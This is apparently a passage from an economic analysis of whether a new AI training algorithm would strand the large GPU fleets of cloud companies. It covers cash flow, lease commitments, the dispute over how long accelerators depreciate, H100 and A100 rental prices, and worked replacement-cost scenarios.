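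However, inference depends on the same technology as training. Google's search engine of 2012 did not need neural networks, so a better way of training them took no work away from its servers. If a new training algorithm also produced models that were cheaper or better to use, people would stop using the old models, and accelerators that couldn't run the new ones would lose their training and inference work together.

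### Cash, debt and long leases

In 2012 Google could pay for its servers from its advertising earnings. The four companies still earn enormous sums, but capital spending now uses up most of that money. Their free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. For Amazon, Google and Meta, it was negative in the latest quarter.

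They have also committed to large future spending. Alphabet has $924 billion in purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in leases that have not yet begun and other obligations. Some of this runs past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Meta's AI commitments come to about $455 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*). Meta will also lease two data-center projects, in Texas from 2028 and in Louisiana from 2029. It is paying 20% of their expected $41 billion cost, so other investors have to provide about $33 billion.

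A company choosing an algorithm should treat a signed commitment like a sunk cost, even though it hasn't spent the money yet, because it must pay whichever algorithm it chooses. The exception is any part it could cancel or renegotiate.

Smaller companies that rent out GPUs often borrow against them. Zeoli writes that such loans run for three to five years and end before the customer's contract does. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *The Second Contract* (2026), three of these companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, have loan agreements that forbid selling the servers in the ordinary course of business.

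*TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) puts the life of a GPU cluster at four to five years and the length of a large data-center lease at 15 years or more. Lenders disliked this mismatch, so Google has begun promising to cover the rent if a tenant can't pay. A tenant with a 15-year lease will probably install three sets of chips, and only the first has to suit today's algorithms.

### The dispute over how long accelerators last

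A company that buys servers for $1 billion spreads the cost over their expected life in its accounts, a practice called depreciation. If it assumes a life of three years instead of six, its annual expense rises from $167 million to $333 million and its profits look lower, though the price is the same. Cloud companies once commonly assumed three or four years. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists the lives given in their latest annual reports. These figures apply to all servers, not only accelerators.

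| Company | Assumed life of servers | Latest change | Effect reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | Cut from 6 to 5 years for some equipment, January 2025 | $1.4 billion more depreciation in 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Raised to 5.5 years for most equipment, January 2025 | $2.92 billion less depreciation in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | None stated | – |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | None stated | – |
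| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised from 5 years, January 2023 | $20 million lower expenses in 2023 |

Amazon and Meta made opposite changes on the same day. Amazon attributes its cut to the faster development of technology, particularly in AI, in its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, accused the large cloud companies of understating their depreciation. He estimated the total at $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. His argument was that they assume lives of five or six years although Nvidia now brings out a new design roughly every year. Spending has risen since then. If servers really last three years, a six-year schedule would understate the yearly depreciation on the estimated purchases of 2026 alone by

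$475 billion ÷ 3 − $475 billion ÷ 6 ≈ $79 billion

The companies replied that their old chips were still in use. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying that A100 GPUs sold six years earlier still ran at full capacity. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that a new customer took a batch of H100s, the A100's successor, at 95% of the original price after an earlier contract for them expired. In August 2026 he announced an A100 contract that runs into 2029, nine years after Nvidia launched the chip.

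Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is also unpersuaded by Burry. A useful life is how long a particular company plans to use a machine, so two companies can honestly give the same server different lives. Companies also have a reason to make realistic estimates, because they must eventually explain any losses from retiring equipment early. Amazon recorded about $920 million of such charges when it shortened its estimates.

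#### Failures and rents

Few accelerators seem to wear out physically within six years. Zeoli cites a research cluster that ran 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days and replaced six cards in total, or about one for every 220 years of combined use. Google's and Microsoft's clouds retired three older Nvidia chips, the K80, V100 and P100, seven to nine years after launch, though the chips still worked.

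Rental prices show whether customers still want the chips. Zeoli and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) give these prices for an H100:

| Date | Price per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | over $8.00 | Rental |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Short-term |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Short-term |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
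| September 2026 | $2.75 | Short-term |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed transactions |

Burry published his estimate a month after contract prices reached their low point, and they rose 38% over the next five months. Over a longer period, the A100's rental price has fallen about 18% a year, from $4.10 an hour on Amazon's cloud in 2020 to between $1.02 and $1.58 now. But an A100 costs only about $0.40 an hour to run, so its owner still makes money.

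Sternstein (2026), in *Charts of the Week*, reports that every GPU model Ornn tracks rented for more in October 2026 than in January. The rents were 9% to 143% higher than if they had fallen in a straight line to zero over six years. He concedes that rents for the A100 and H100 had spent more time below that line than above it. He wrote in the newsletter of a16z, a firm that invests in AI.

Burry's claim that the chips don't last long enough to justify a six-year depreciation schedule looks weak on this evidence, but the recent prices also reflect a shortage. Rajgopal (2026) adds in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a chip still working doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment was worthwhile. A company can keep an old chip busy even when the same computing power would cost much less to buy than the chip's value in the accounts.

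Both sides of the debate over how well accelerators hold their value are arguing about newer chips that run the same kind of model. People rent A100s to run today's neural networks, so rental prices can't be used to judge how well an accelerator would hold its value if the algorithm changed.

Long chip lives also make it more expensive to switch to a different kind of chip. If Burry were right, owners would have to replace most of their chips within three years anyway, so switching would cost them less.

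### The replacement rule at 2026 prices

The replacement rule compares an old machine's running cost with the full cost of a new one, and Zeoli gives enough figures to apply it to an H100. He assumes that it cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network, and that it works 6,132 hours a year, or 70% of the time. Running it costs $0.40 an hour. If it lasts six years and the price is still the same, a new H100 costs

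$40,000 ÷ (6 × 6,132 hours) + $0.40 ≈ $1.49 per hour of work

An owner with no other use for an old H100 is better off keeping it until a new machine can do the same work for less than $0.40. A new H100 costs 3.7 times that much for the same work.

Using the old card for the owner's own work effectively costs $2.35 an hour if the owner could rent it out at that price. Even buying another H100 would then be cheaper, at $1.49 an hour. This helps explain why companies buy new accelerators as fast as they can and still keep their old ones.

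#### Case 1: the new algorithm runs well on present accelerators

If the new algorithm consisted mostly of large matrix products but needed only a tenth as many operations, owners would change their software and keep their chips. Old and new chips would benefit equally, so a new chip would still have to be 3.7 times as cheap as an H100 before an owner with no other use for its old cards should switch them off.

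Even a small gain would pay for new software at a large company. At the contract price, a year's work on 100,000 H100s is worth

100,000 × 6,132 hours × $2.35 ≈ $1.44 billion

An algorithm that saved 10% of that would free chip time worth $144 million a year, nearly ten times the guessed $15 million cost of moving Google's teams off DistBelief.

If each chip did ten times as much work and demand grew only threefold, owners would have far too many chips, and rents would fall. An H100's rent would have to fall 83%, from $2.35 to $0.40, before its owner would save money by switching it off. An A100 rents for $1.30, so a 69% fall would be enough, and owners would switch off these older chips first.

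The companies seem to expect demand to keep up. Meta expects to cut the cost of running Muse, its personal agent, by more than 90% within a year. Yet early guidance from the large companies points to higher capital spending in 2027, which Fitzgerald thinks could reach a trillion dollars.

#### Case 2: the new algorithm runs at a fraction of the speed

Suppose the algorithm fits the hardware poorly, and a chip designed for it would run it much faster. The table compares the cost of the work that this chip does in an hour, assuming the chip would cost as much to buy and run as an H100.

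| Speed of an H100 compared with the special chip | Old H100, no other use | Old H100 that could earn $2.35 an hour | New special chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $0.40 | $2.35 | $1.49 |
| Half | $0.80 | $4.70 | $1.49 |
| A quarter | $1.60 | $9.40 | $1.49 |
| A fiftieth | $20.00 | $117.50 | $1.49 |

If the GPUs have no other work, their owner should keep using them if they run at half the speed of special chips, but buy special chips if the GPUs run at only a quarter of that speed. If the owner's current models still earn money, the owner should buy special chips even for a small gain and leave the GPUs to run those models, much as Google left its CPU servers to run search.

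But until someone makes the special chip, owners can only compare the new algorithm with the old one on the same GPUs. They should adopt it only if it needs few enough operations to make up for running them more slowly.

Dong (董) reports in *顶尖风投a16z* that Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, calculated whether a specialized chip would pay for itself. Casado estimates that training a leading model costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and that earning this back takes about $10 billion of spending on inference. A chip that made inference 20% more efficient would save $2 billion, which he says is enough to develop the chip.

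Once the special chip existed, a huge GPU fleet would give little protection against competitors. A million H100s at $40,000 each cost $40 billion. At a fiftieth of the special chip's speed, they could do as much of the new work as 20,000 special chips, which a newcomer could buy for $800 million.

#### Case 3: the new algorithm needs other hardware, or hardly any

If accelerators couldn't usefully run the new algorithm at all, their owners would stop training on them but continue to serve the existing models. How long they could do so would depend on the price of the same tasks on the new systems. Owners would have reason to switch off an H100 that now earns $2.35 an hour only if the new systems pushed the price of its work down to about a sixth of today's level. For an A100 earning $1.30, the price would have to fall to less than a third. If prices fell by less, owners would earn less but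 keep the chips running.

A borrower would be in trouble much sooner. Suppose it financed an H100 entirely with a four-year loan. Ignoring interest, it would need

$40,000 ÷ (4 × 6,132 hours) + $0.40 ≈ $2.03 per hour

A rent of $1 would not repay the loan, but it would still exceed the cost of running the card. The lender or a new owner would therefore keep the card in use. Who took the loss would depend on the debt, and owners could go bankrupt long before their machines were shut down.

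Recent buyers would lose the most. By Zeoli's estimate, an H100 bought in 2023 earned about $65,000 after running costs in its first three years, so it has already paid for itself. A card bought now for $40,000 and rented at $2.35 an hour would take more than three years to pay for itself. Fleets are also young. If a fleet grows by 50% a year and each chip lasts six years, 61% of its chips are no more than two years old.

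The possible loss can be roughly estimated by assuming that servers and networking equipment make up 65% of the four companies' capital spending, are bought evenly through the year, and lose value evenly over six years. The equipment bought from 2024 to 2026 would then still be worth about $700 billion in the companies' accounts at the end of 2026. That figure again includes ordinary servers, which would remain useful. The corresponding guess for Google in 2012 was at most $80 million of equipment, all of it reusable.

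An algorithm that needed very little hardware would not necessarily make the fleets worthless. If it ran on GPUs, as Byrnes expects his brain-like algorithm to, the result would resemble the first case, but with a much greater risk of a glut. If each task needed a thousandth as much computing, people would have to want a thousand times as many tasks done to keep every chip busy.

### Would today's stakes slow a change?

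Lenders could slow a move to new chips at some companies. A company can't sell its GPUs to pay for other chips if its loan agreement forbids the sale. Its lenders may also prefer that it keep renting out its current chips rather than experiment with new ones. But this restricts the companies that rent out GPUs more than the laboratories that rent them. Once its contract ended, a laboratory could leave with its new algorithm, and the owner would have to find another customer.

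Supply contracts tie more of the industry to present chips. OpenAI has agreed to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium capacity, and Anthropic has secured up to five. A company that must pay for these chips anyway spends almost nothing extra to use them, so an algorithm that needs a different chip has to be much better to justify buying that chip. Patel and colleagues add that Nvidia has invested in several GPU rental companies, which gives those companies a reason to avoid competing hardware. According to Casado, suppliers have also sold their output of key components through 2028. A new chip would have to compete for manufacturing and memory with orders placed years earlier.

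Renting a thousand H100s at $2.75 an hour each costs about $2 million a month, and a laboratory's managers may well prefer to spend that on a method that already works. Casado has seen resellers ask four times the original price for GPUs, but small experiments are still affordable. Renting eight H100s for a week costs about $3,700, close to what the Toronto group would have paid for its two cards and a good computer in 2012. A shortage would therefore mainly delay large tests.

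But large buyers already change hardware for much smaller gains than those in the last two cases. Patel and colleagues estimate that Google's current TPU costs outside customers up to about 30% less per hour than Nvidia's GB200. Anthropic agreed to take a million TPUs, buying 400,000 of them for about $10 billion. Patel and colleagues also estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia fleet before deploying any TPUs, because it could credibly threaten to leave. These companies kept the same learning algorithm, which made their software changes easier, but past spending on Nvidia's chips evidently did not hold them back.

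A company without a fleet would have even less reason to wait. It could rent GPUs if the new algorithm suited them, or put all its money into other hardware if it didn't. An established company could refuse to follow only while its customers stayed with the old models.

Rapid growth would also help the established companies switch. If they kept expanding their fleets by 50% a year and bought only the new kind of chip, it would make up 61% of their machines after two years, compared with a third in a fleet that wasn't growing. The wait for the chip could be as long, since Dean estimates that a design needs 18 to 24 months to reach a data center, even without a queue for parts.
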